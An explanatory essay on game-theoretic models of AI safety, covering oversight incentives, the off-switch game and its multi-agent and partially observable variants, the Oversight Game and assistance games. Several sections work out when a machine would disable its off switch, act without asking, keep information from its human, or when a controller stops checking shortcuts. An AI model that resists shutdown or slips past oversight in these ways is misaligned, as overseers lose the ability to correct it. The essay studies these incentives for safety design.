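# How Separate Payoffs for Each Party Shape Behaviour in Game Models of AI Safety

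## Players, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best action for one decision-maker depends on what the others do. AI safety researchers use it to model interactions among people and AI systems, such as a person and a robot that the person can switch off, two systems that argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, a program that writes code and another that looks for mistakes in it, or a company and its regulator. Such a model has several parties, which game theorists usually call players. Each party makes choices and has a payoff, a number it is assumed to make as large as it can.

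A model with separate payoffs has one payoff function per party, and these functions need not agree. For example, a building firm may earn a fee for each house that passes inspection, while the inspector earns a bonus for each fault found. If the inspector's employer starts paying per house approved instead, the inspector has less reason to look hard. The firm then has a reason to skimp, even though its own contract is unchanged, because its best choice depends on what the inspector will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry contrasts kicking a rock down a hill, which requires considering only the rock's mass and the slope, with kicking a person down the hill, which requires considering what that person expects and will do in return.

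Many of the models have the same three roles. The designer sets the environment, the rules or the other parties' scores. The controller directs or checks another party, or is able to stop it. The subordinate does the work.

### Strategies and equilibria

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry defines a game as two or more parties, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function. In *Game Theory Basics I*, Nachbar (2023) writes party *i*'s strategy set as *Sᵢ* and its payoff function as *uᵢ*, where *uᵢ* depends on the strategies of all the parties.

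A **strategy** is a complete plan for what a party does at every point where it might have to choose. "Inspect every tenth house, and every house by a firm with a past fault" is one strategy, even though it covers many houses. A **payoff** is the number a party receives for an outcome. It can represent money or winning, and it can include what others receive. An altruist's payoff, for example, might be the sum of everyone's prizes. Some AI safety models score a party by regret, the gap between the best return achievable in an environment and the return the agent gets there.

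The absolute size of a payoff has little effect on behaviour. Nachbar gives a party two options, one worth 5 or 11 depending on what the opponent does, the other worth 2 or 14. The party behaves exactly as it would if the first option were worth 1 or 0 and the second 0 or 1. Multiplying all of a party's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change its choices, and neither does adding a bonus that doesn't depend on what the party does. A designer who wants different behaviour has to change the differences in payoff between the party's options.

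A **best response** is the strategy that gives a party its highest payoff against what the others are doing. For example, paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock. A **dominant strategy** is a best response to everything the others might do. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. They get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Defecting is dominant because it gives a player 6 instead of 4 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

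A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation. A game can also have more than one equilibrium. If two players each get 10 when both choose left, 1 when both choose right and nothing otherwise, then both matching pairs are equilibria, and the definition gives no reason to expect the players to reach the better one.

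Some games have no equilibrium in which every party sticks to a single action. In matching pennies, two parties each show a coin, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Whatever the coins show, one party would have done better by showing the other side. The equilibrium is in **mixed strategies**, in which each party chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Here, each party shows heads with probability one half. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many parties and actions has at least one equilibrium if parties can use mixed strategies.

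In a mixed equilibrium, each party's payoffs determine how its opponent randomises. This is because a party will randomise between two actions only if both give it the same expected payoff, and whether they do depends on the opponent's probabilities. Suppose the matcher's payoff for two heads rises from 1 to 3, and every other payoff stays the same. If the opponent shows heads with probability *q*, the matcher now expects 3*q* − (1 − *q*) from heads and (1 − *q*) − *q* from tails, and the two are equal at *q* = 1/3. In the new equilibrium, the opponent shows heads a third of the time instead of half, even though its own payoffs have not changed, and the matcher still shows heads half the time.

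All of this assumes that the parties choose without seeing each other's choice. A **Stackelberg equilibrium**, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the outcome when one party, the leader, commits to a strategy first and the followers respond as best they can. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, state it as two conditions: the follower would play a best response to any strategy the leader might choose, and the leader picks the strategy that does best for itself given those responses. For example, two people want to meet at one of two places, A or B. Meeting at A is worth 8 to the first person and 10 to the second. Meeting at B is worth 10 to the first and 8 to the second, and missing each other is worth nothing to either. Both meetings are Nash equilibria. If the first person can commit to B and the second sees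 this, the second does best to go to B too, and the first gets 10.

The leader may also be able to change the payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders who commit both to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. A designer who sets other parties' scores is in much the same position.

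### Common, opposed and separate payoffs

Under a **common payoff**, every party receives the same number for each outcome. *Game Theory Week 1*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road, who both get 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they do not. No party has a reason to deceive or exploit another, but the drivers can still crash, because each can share the other's goal without knowing which side the other will pick.

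With **zero-sum payoffs**, one party's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in matching pennies. The payoffs can add up to any fixed total, not just zero, because adding a constant to a party's payoffs doesn't change its choices. The lecture slides *From Optimality to Equilibrium* limit purely competitive games to two players, because three cannot all have exactly opposed interests. Zero-sum games are unusually predictable because each has a value *V* such that one party can secure at least *V* on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can prevent that party from averaging more than *V*.

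**Separate scoring** gives each party its own payoff function, which may partly agree with the others'. For example, the two people choosing a meeting place both want to meet but prefer different places. Separate scoring is also the only arrangement in which a designer can change one party's score without changing the others'. Under a common payoff, any change affects everyone. In a zero-sum game, each point one side gains is a point the other loses, so changing only one side's score means the game is no longer zero-sum, as happened in matching pennies with the larger prize for two heads.

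### A worked example: check or trust

A designer, a controller and a subordinate produce a job together. The subordinate gets 5 for an accepted job, minus 2 if it worked carefully, and 0 for a shortcut that the controller catches. The controller commits to Check or Trust, and the subordinate sees this choice before acting. Check always exposes a shortcut but reduces the controller's payoff by 1. Trust lets every job through with no deduction. Before the controller moves, the designer chooses one of two rules for scoring the controller. The first gives the controller the true quality of the work, which is 4 for a careful job and 0 for a shortcut. The second gives it 4 for every accepted job.

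| Controller's and subordinate's choices | Subordinate's payoff | Controller's payoff, scored on true quality | Controller's payoff, scored on accepted jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, careful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Check, shortcut | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Trust, careful | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Trust, shortcut | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Backward induction solves such a game by working backwards from the last move. If the controller chooses Check, the subordinate gets 3 for care and 0 for a shortcut, so it is careful. If the controller chooses Trust, the subordinate gets 3 for care and 5 for a shortcut, so it takes the shortcut. The controller can foresee both replies, so it is choosing between "Check, careful" and "Trust, shortcut". If it is scored on true quality, these outcomes give it 3 and 0, so it checks. If it is scored on accepted jobs, they give it 3 and 4, so it trusts, and the subordinate takes the shortcut even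 though the subordinate's own payoffs are the same in both cases.

The two rules differ only in the row for an undetected shortcut. In general, the controller checks when its credit for a careful job exceeds its credit for an undetected shortcut by more than the payoff it loses by checking, which is 1 here. The difference in credit is 4 under the quality rule and 0 under the acceptance rule, so the controller checks only under the quality rule. A designer could also blend the two, with weight *w* on quality and 1 − *w* on acceptance. An undetected shortcut then gives the controller 4(1 − *w*), which is less than the 3 it gets by checking once *w* exceeds one quarter, so a fairly small weight on quality is enough to restore checking.

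Changing the subordinate's score has much less effect here. Suppose the designer keeps the acceptance rule but makes a caught shortcut earn −10 instead of 0. The subordinate is still careful under Check and still takes the shortcut under Trust, the controller still compares 3 with 4, and no one ever incurs the penalty. Doubling the subordinate's reward to 10 also changes nothing.

The designer has a payoff too. If it values a careful job at 4 and a shortcut at 0, the quality rule brings it 4 and the acceptance rule 0, so it should be willing to give up as much as 4 to find out the true quality of the work. Acceptance is attractive as a score because the designer can observe it without giving up any payoff. The example also depends on the controller being committed to its announced choice. A controller free to change its mind would announce Check and then not check, because a careful job brings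 it 4 without checking and 3 with it.

### Payoffs as goals and as training signals

There are two ways to read a number such as the subordinate's 5. In economics, a payoff usually describes what a party wants, or at least what it would choose. Nachbar stresses that parties then maximise their payoffs by definition, so if somebody would choose differently, the modeller has written down the wrong payoffs. The party does not need to have a mind. Since Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s, many theorists have taken utility to be whatever an agent's behaviour consistently makes more likely, which lets them apply the theory to bees and firms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that selection can produce the relevant dispositions without deliberation. Biologists similarly treat variants of a gene as strategies and expected numbers of offspring as payoffs.

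For a trained AI system, the payoff is a training signal. Reinforcement learning runs a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions), gives the result a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) use "incentive" only to mean that the training signal raises the probability of a behaviour. If undetected shortcuts get a reward of 5 and careful jobs get 3, training makes shortcuts more common, and predicting this requires no assumption about what the system wants.

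The difference matters most outside training. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward reinforces whatever computations produced it, and that a trained agent generally will not come to care about reward itself. Suppose an agent gets its reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for gaining reward, and both kinds of agent earn the same score until a red object is placed somewhere else. A commenter on the essay objected that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network, does search for policies that collect a lot of reward. That may be enough for a game model that predicts behaviour only in situations like those in training, but it does not justify treating the payoff table as a list of the system's goals.

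A score can also differ from what the designer wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. Accepted jobs are a means, useful to the designer as long as acceptance goes along with good work.

If the game is read as a model of training, an equilibrium result holds only as far as training reaches the equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game it creates leads to correct answers on almost all questions. Applying this to a trained system also requires assuming that training ends at an equilibrium, and it may not. In matching pennies, for example, if each player keeps switching to the best response to the other's last move, the matcher copies heads, the opponent switches to tails,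 the matcher follows, the opponent returns to heads, and the cycle repeats without ever settling.

Better learning rules converge in some classes of game, including two-player zero-sum games. For games in general, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, report that seven decades of work have produced no rule that is both easy to compute at each step and certain to reach a Nash equilibrium. An earlier paper, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), proves that for some games no learning dynamics converge to the equilibria. Biggar and colleagues narrow that result. The proof needs a game with an exact numerical coincidence in its payoffs and a strict definition of convergence. In almost all games, a rule that heads straight for one chosen equilibrium would reach it, but computing a single step of that rule is as hard as computing the equilibrium.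 Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule certain to converge has a similar difficulty, but nobody has proved it.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) gives a more hopeful theorem, that a simple rule reaches an equilibrium in definite actions in nearly all games that have one. The theorem requires far more parties than each has actions, so it is of little help with two or three parties. Agarwal and colleagues study a game closer to check-or-trust, in which one system solves problems and another audits it. Under their main assumptions, the game's only equilibrium is mixed. Behaviour near that equilibrium does not in general settle there, and adjusting the weights of the two networks may not be able to produce it.

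Check-or-trust has an easier equilibrium, with definite actions, but the order of training still matters. The controller's scores reflect the subordinate's replies only after the subordinate has faced both Check and Trust often enough to learn a different reply to each. If the controller's training starts while the subordinate is still careful under both, the controller scores 4 for Trust and 3 for Check, even under the quality rule, so training pushes it towards Trust.

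## A human with an off switch and machines that share the human's payoff

In check-or-trust, the controller decided whether to look at the subordinate's work, but in another family of models the subordinate decides whether the controller can intervene. A person can switch a machine off unless the machine disables the switch first. Researchers call a system **corrigible** if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

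Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on. A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if it is switched off, so preventing a shutdown helps with the task even if nobody gave the robot a survival instinct. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, list four proposed remedies. Designers could make the machine indifferent to shutdown by giving it the same payoff whether or not it is shut down, keep it from learning that shutdown is possible, or make it prefer being off. They could also make it uncertain about what people want but leave it believing that people know. The off-switch game models this last remedy.

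### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the machine three choices. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off, or switch itself off. The human and the machine receive the same payoff, which is *U* if the action runs and 0 if it does not. The human knows *U* but cannot write it down for the machine, which has only a probability distribution over the possible values of *U*.

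Suppose the action's payoff *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the machine waits, a rational human allows the action when *U* is +10 and stops it when *U* is −10, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Switching off yields 0. Waiting yields 4 more than acting at once because the human prevents an average harm of 0.4 × 10 = 4.

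Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. Greater confidence weakens the incentive to wait but does not remove it. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.99, acting has an expected payoff of 9.8 and waiting 9.9.

The result requires the human's decision to depend on *U*. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would bring an average of only 1, and the machine would do better to disable the switch. The result also assumes that asking the human does not reduce either party's payoff. If asking lowered both payoffs by more than 4 in the first example, or by more than 0.1 in the second, the machine would do better to act without asking. Finally, the human must be the machine's only source of information about *U*.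 Otherwise, the machine could disable the switch, learn *U* some other way, and then decide for itself, with the same average of 6.

### A private bonus for the machine

Now give the machine an extra *k* whenever the action runs, and leave the human's payoff as it was.

| Machine's choice | Human's expected payoff | Machine's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 2 | 2 + *k* |
| Wait | 6 | 6 + 0.6*k* |
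| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is at least as good for the machine as acting when 6 + 0.6*k* ≥ 2 + *k*, that is, when *k* is at most 10. If the bonus *k* is 12, the machine gets 14 by acting and 13.2 by waiting, so it acts. The human's expected payoff then drops from 6 to 2, even though nobody changed how the human is scored.

The threshold equals the size of the harm and does not depend on its probability. Acting and waiting lead to different outcomes only if the human would press the switch, which happens when *U* is −10. In that case, acting gives the machine *k* − 10 and waiting gives it 0. If the chance of harm fell from 0.4 to 0.01, the machine would still wait for any bonus up to 10. If running the action instead carries a private penalty, the machine does best to switch itself off once the penalty exceeds 10.

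### A human who makes mistakes

A machine with no private bonus can still have a reason to bypass the switch if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. In the numerical example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting brings 6 − 10*e*, so the machine does better by acting once *e* exceeds 0.4. A machine that is certain of *U* can gain nothing by waiting, so any chance of a mistake that lowers the payoff makes waiting worse than its best alternative.

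In this model, wrongful shutdowns give the machine an incentive to disable the switch, while wrongful approvals only remove the benefit of leaving it in place. If the human approves everything, the machine gets 2 by waiting, the same as by acting, so it has no reason to bypass the switch. If the human also stops good actions, the machine gets less by waiting than by acting.

Wängberg and colleagues show that an error-prone human is equivalent to a rational player who has the same payoff as the machine with some probability, and the exact opposite payoff otherwise. The machine therefore doesn't know whether it is playing a common-payoff game or a zero-sum game. For any beliefs the machine might have, the value of waiting is then the gain from good actions that the human correctly allows, minus the harm from bad actions that the human wrongly allows, each weighted by its probability.

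Most later work models human error by assuming that the human allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where *β* measures irrationality. If *β* is close to 0, the human nearly always chooses correctly, and if it is very large, the human allows any action with a probability of about 50%. Mistakes are more common when less is at stake. With *β* = 1, for example, the human allows an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 5 about 99% of the time.

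Suppose the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that waiting is then at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*).

With *σ* = 1 and *β* = 1, the machine defers when it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts if the expected value is above this range and switches itself off if the value is below it. Doubling the standard deviation *σ* widens the range to between −2 and 2, while doubling *β* instead narrows it to between −0.25 and 0.25.

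The proof for a positive mean compares waiting with acting. These differ only when the human presses the switch, so the gain from waiting is the average of −*U* times the probability of a press. Absorbing one factor of that probability into the bell curve lowers the curve's mean by *σ*²/(2*β*) without changing its shape. The remaining function has opposite values at *U* and −*U*, so the average is zero when the shifted curve is centred on zero, which means *μ* = *σ*²/(2*β*).

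Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated what happens when a designer tries to make a machine defer by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. The machine received a noisy signal of a customer's preferences. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait, but the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from exaggerating uncertainty grew with the number of actions available, because a machine that discounts good evidence is worse at choosing which action to propose.

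### When both sides have private information

So far the human has known everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) models a human and a machine that each see only part of the situation. They still share a payoff, and the human is rational.

In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The machine writes code that is equally likely to be legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the machine knows which. Both get 0 if the code isn't run. If it is run, their shared payoff is as follows:

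| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the human has to decide from the version number alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she allows it. The average payoff is 1. The pair does better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. She then knows that any request concerns modern code, and she approves it only on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to 7/4, and Garber and colleagues prove that no other pair of strategies does as well.

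The machine bypasses the switch here because doing so makes its requests informative. If it could tell the human which code it had written, always waiting would be best, since she could then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average payoff of 2. In general, the pair loses nothing by letting one side decide if that side knows everything relevant that the other knows, so a machine can always defer to a better-informed human and never needs to defer to a less-informed one.

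Between these extremes, a machine does not always defer more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant that has three equally likely versions.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the machine to always wait for her approval. She approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the best plan is for the machine to run code A without asking and wait with code B, which she approves on 1.1 and 2.0. The code then runs in every case except code B on 1.0, which is worth −5, and the average rises to 4/3. The pair could not block only that case when she couldn't tell 1.0 from 1.1. Giving the machine less information can also make it defer less. A bug-fixing assistant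 that can no longer tell "some" bugs from "many" may stop asking about either.

Letting the machine send more messages has equally irregular effects on how often it defers. The long version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a machine that faces one of three situations, two rare and risky and one common and mostly safe. When the machine cannot send messages, the best plan is for it always to wait for the human. When it can choose between two messages, it can tell the human which risky situation has arisen, and act without asking in the common one. With the paper's payoffs, this plan only ties with one in which the machine always waits, but slightly raising one payoff makes it strictly better. The machine then defers only in the two rare situations. With a third message, it can report everything it sees and goes back to always waiting.

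When the human and the machine both play optimally, more information or more messages never lower their common payoff. But a less sophisticated human, who draws no conclusion from being asked, can do worse with better information. In one example, the average payoff is 1/3 when such a human sees everything available to her and 1/2 when some of it is hidden. Even a machine with exactly her payoff could therefore have a reason to keep information from her.

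Garber and colleagues argue that skipping the human can be a safety problem even when it raises her payoff. The payoff function may leave out part of what people care about, and a machine that maximises it without asking gives them no chance to correct the omission. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such examples arise outside constructed games. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids the problem by replacing the single common payoff with a small set of separate utilities for the machine, in strict order of priority, with those that protect human control ranked above the task. This design guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game.

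### Several machines and one human

A human may also oversee several machines whose actions affect one another. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the off-switch problem to this setting and shows that suitable uncertainty can produce deference in particular cases. Agrawal and colleagues ask more generally whether machines that would each defer when working alone will all defer together.

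Each machine chooses to act, wait or switch off, without seeing what the others choose. A machine is *individually corrigible* if, when all the other machines are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. This is the same as being corrigible in the original game. *Group corrigibility* has two conditions, both limited to Nash equilibria in which no machine randomises. All the machines waiting must be one of these equilibria, and in each of them waiting must be at least as good for every machine as acting or switching off.

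The human and all the machines receive the same realised payoff. The machines' expected payoffs can still differ, as if the designer had scored them separately, because each machine has its own beliefs and knows the others' beliefs without adopting them.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a marketing manager who oversees two machines, each controlling an advertising campaign. If only one campaign runs, the firm earns *u*₁ or *u*₂. If both run, they split the budget 40/60 and the firm earns 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each machine believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, each with a variance of 1. The manager knows the true values but makes errors, with *β* = 1. Each cell below gives machine 1's expected payoff, then machine 2's.

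| | Machine 2 acts | Machine 2 waits | Machine 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Machine 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Machine 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Both machines are individually corrigible, since 0.48 is just under the limit of 0.5. If machine 2 is off, machine 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. But if machine 2 waits, machine 1 expects 0.41 from acting and 0.39 from waiting, so mutual waiting is not an equilibrium. Once machine 1 acts, machine 2 expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Machine 1 still does better by acting, since it then expects −0.10 from acting and −0.18 from waiting. Mutual action is the only equilibrium without randomisation, and both machines expect less from it than from mutual waiting, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

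If one machine waits while the other acts, the manager can run both campaigns or only the acting machine's campaign. The waiting machine expects that running only the other campaign would lose money, and it can rule out that outcome by acting. Waiting is risky only because the manager makes errors. A perfectly rational manager would always pick the better option, so waiting would be at least as good as acting, whatever the machines believed and however their actions combined.

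#### When corrigibility carries over to the group

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if payoffs are additive, meaning that two actions together are worth *u*₁ + *u*₂. The human's decision about each machine then depends only on the worth of that machine's own action. Whatever machine 2 does adds the same amount to each of machine 1's three options, so it doesn't affect which one is best. If every machine is individually corrigible, each does at least as well by waiting as by doing anything else, whatever the others do. If each machine on its own strictly prefers to wait, the only equilibrium without randomisation is the one where they all wait. The proof works for any beliefs and any number of machines.

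In the advertising example, if payoffs were additive and machine 2 acted, machine 1's expected payoff would be 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 from acting and about 0.49 − 0.48 = 0.01 from waiting, so it would wait.

For other ways of combining payoffs, Agrawal and colleagues derive a *marginal contribution principle*. Let *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂) be the payoff when both machines act. Machine 1's marginal contribution is *z* = *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂) − *u*₂, the difference its action makes when machine 2 is acting. If machine 2 is acting, machine 1 waits exactly when it would wait in a single-machine game where the action was worth *z*.

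In the advertising example, *z* is 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂. Machine 1 expects this to be 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384, with a variance of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The Gaussian condition allows a mean of at most 0.16, which 0.384 exceeds, so machine 1 acts. Sharing the budget makes the machine's contribution less uncertain, while its pessimism about the other campaign keeps the expected value high. For machine 2 the mean is 0.576 and the limit is 0.36, so it acts too. A more reliable manager, with a lower *β*, would raise both limits. If *β* were below 0.625, machine 2 would no longer act when machine 1 acts, so mutual action would no longer be an equilibrium.

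Small departures from additivity can break the guarantee. Suppose running both actions adds 0.15 to *u*₁ + *u*₂. With *σ* = 1 and *β* = 1, a machine that values its own action at 0.4 defers when alone, but its marginal contribution is 0.55, above the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the additive case is a knife-edge. That is true of a guarantee covering every individually corrigible machine, but a machine that valued its action at 0.2 would still defer, so the machines at risk are those already close to the limit.

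The results come from theory and calculation, not from tests of trained systems. The machines cannot talk, move in sequence or revise their beliefs, and Agrawal and colleagues note that adding any of these abilities could help or hurt. The model also has only one human, so it leaves out conflicts between people with different payoffs.

### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game covers a single decision, while *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a long series of them. An AI system has already learned a policy, now fixed, that proposes an action at each step. The machine player is a separate control layer, which chooses *play* to run the action or *ask* to defer. At the same time, the human chooses *trust* or *oversee*. The proposed action runs unless the machine asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can replace the action or shut the system down.

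The human cannot override a machine that plays, so safety depends on whether the machine asks. But if it asks too often, the human stops giving useful answers, according to the plain-language summary of *The Oversight Game*. The original off-switch game is the special case with one decision, a human who always oversees, and shutdown as the only correction.

#### Potential games and the alignment guarantee

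Overman and Bayati's main theorem concerns **potential games**. In such a game, all parties share one function, called the potential. Whenever one party alone changes its strategy, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential does. Every common-payoff game is a potential game, with the common payoff as the potential. The parties' payoffs can also differ, provided that each equals the potential plus a term that depends only on what the other parties do. In a game with many steps, the same condition applies to each party's value, which is the expected sum of its future rewards, with later rewards discounted.

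Under the theorem, if the machine gains by switching from ask to play in some state, the human does not lose. The theorem also requires the *ask-burden assumption*, that the human's extra term does not fall when the machine asks less. Suppose the switch raises the machine's value by 3. The machine's extra term depends only on the human's strategy, which has not changed, so the potential must have risen by 3. The human's value rises by 3 plus any change in the human's extra term. The assumption rules out a fall in that term, so the human gains at least 3. The assumption would fail for a human who benefits from the questions themselves, for example by learning from them.

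The potential condition rules out even a small private bonus of the kind considered earlier. Suppose that, in a single decision, the action is worth *v* to the human and *v* + *k* to the machine, and oversight always means shutdown. The parties start at play and trust, and change one choice at a time. The machine switches to ask, and its payoff stays the same. The human switches to oversee and loses *v*. The machine switches back to play and gains *v* + *k*. The human switches back to trust, and the human's payoff stays the same. The parties are back where they started, so an exact potential requires these payoff changes to add up to 0. They add up to *k*, so an exact potential exists only if *k* is 0.

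Overman and Bayati prove a weaker result for parties whose rewards differ slightly. If each party's reward is a shared part plus a private part of at most *κ* per step, a change in play that benefits the machine can reduce the human's payoff by at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. This bound can be loose. With *γ* = 0.99 and *κ* = 0.5, it allows a loss of 200.

#### A shared reward for safety

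The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the human and the machine the same reward. Overman and Bayati build one from three penalties: *λ* whenever an unsafe action runs, *c*_ask whenever the machine asks, and *c*_over whenever the human oversees. No one needs to know the reward that originally trained the policy, but the designer must specify which actions are unsafe. The machine learns to defer because of that specification, whereas in the off-switch game it deferred because the human knew something she could not write down.

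Among all joint strategies that never run an unsafe action, at least one has the lowest oversight cost. Overman and Bayati prove that neither party can improve on it alone without giving up safety. That does not make it the only equilibrium. Suppose the proposed action is certain to be unsafe, with *λ* = 50 and both oversight costs at 0.1. The common payoff for that one decision is:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
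|---|---|---|
| **Machine plays** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **Machine asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

It is an equilibrium for the machine to ask and the human to oversee, but it is also an equilibrium for the machine to play and the human to trust. If the human trusts, a request only lowers the shared payoff, and so does oversight if the machine plays. A guarantee that learning converges to a Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee safety. In practice the unsafe equilibrium is fragile, because the human does better by overseeing once the machine asks more than 0.2% of the time. If training starts with frequent requests and oversight, the incentives favour the safe outcome.

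#### Experiments

Overman and Bayati tested the shared reward in a gridworld, a simulated map on which an agent moves one square at a time. They trained a policy to cross a 10 × 12 grid along efficient dirt paths, then froze it and added lava in three places on its route. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so oversight replaced a proposed move with a random safe one. The penalties were 50 for entering lava, 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, and 0.05 per step.

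The machine and the human learned separately, each from the shared reward. Both started by intervening about half the time, and the violation rate was about 15%. Within 2,500 rounds of training the violation rate fell to zero, and the two ended up asking and overseeing on 28.2% of steps, mainly near lava. The agent still reached the goal, even though the human's corrections were random, because the frozen policy could find a new route once the agent was off the dangerous path.

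In a second version, asking reduced only the machine's payoff, by 0.05, and overseeing reduced only the human's, by 0.5. The machine then asked on about 40% of steps and the human oversaw on about 32%, still with no violations. The theoretical bound for this case is 200, four times the penalty for entering lava, so the evidence that unequal deductions are harmless here comes from the experiment rather than the bound.

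Overman and Bayati also ran a test with language models, using 144 scenarios in which an assistant has to carry out an ambiguous request. In one, a user asks it to give party guests access to a smart lock but does not say when the access should end. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, trained separately, played the machine and the human. After training, the machine asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones in held-out scenarios, and the simulated human oversaw at 99.8% and 2.7%. Both models had instructions to intervene when a task was ambiguous or risky, and they already did so at about 85% of risky steps when training began. Their behaviour changed more at safe steps, where both had initially intervened 40–50% of the time. The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but no real person took part, so it does not show whether people would learn the same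 habits.

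## Several people with different payoffs and one machine serving them all

A machine that shares a person's payoff still has to find out what that payoff is. In the off-switch game, it learns only from whether the person lets an action run, while in an **assistance game** it can learn from everything the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and a robot receive identical payoffs but only the person knows the payoff function. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible functions and updates it as it watches the person act.

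In one example, a paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If *θ* is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two staples if only her own items counted. But the robot would take this as a sign that she clearly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. This works because the robot knows how she chooses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole strategy.

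The model also works at a larger scale. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ structures. Human players needed significantly fewer actions with its help.

In both cases the machine serves one person, who has no reason to mislead it.

### Why people misreport

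*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several principals, the people the machine acts for. Each person has a separate payoff function, and the machine's payoff is the sum of theirs. The machine still benefits from learning what everyone likes, but each person now wants it to favour their own preferences.

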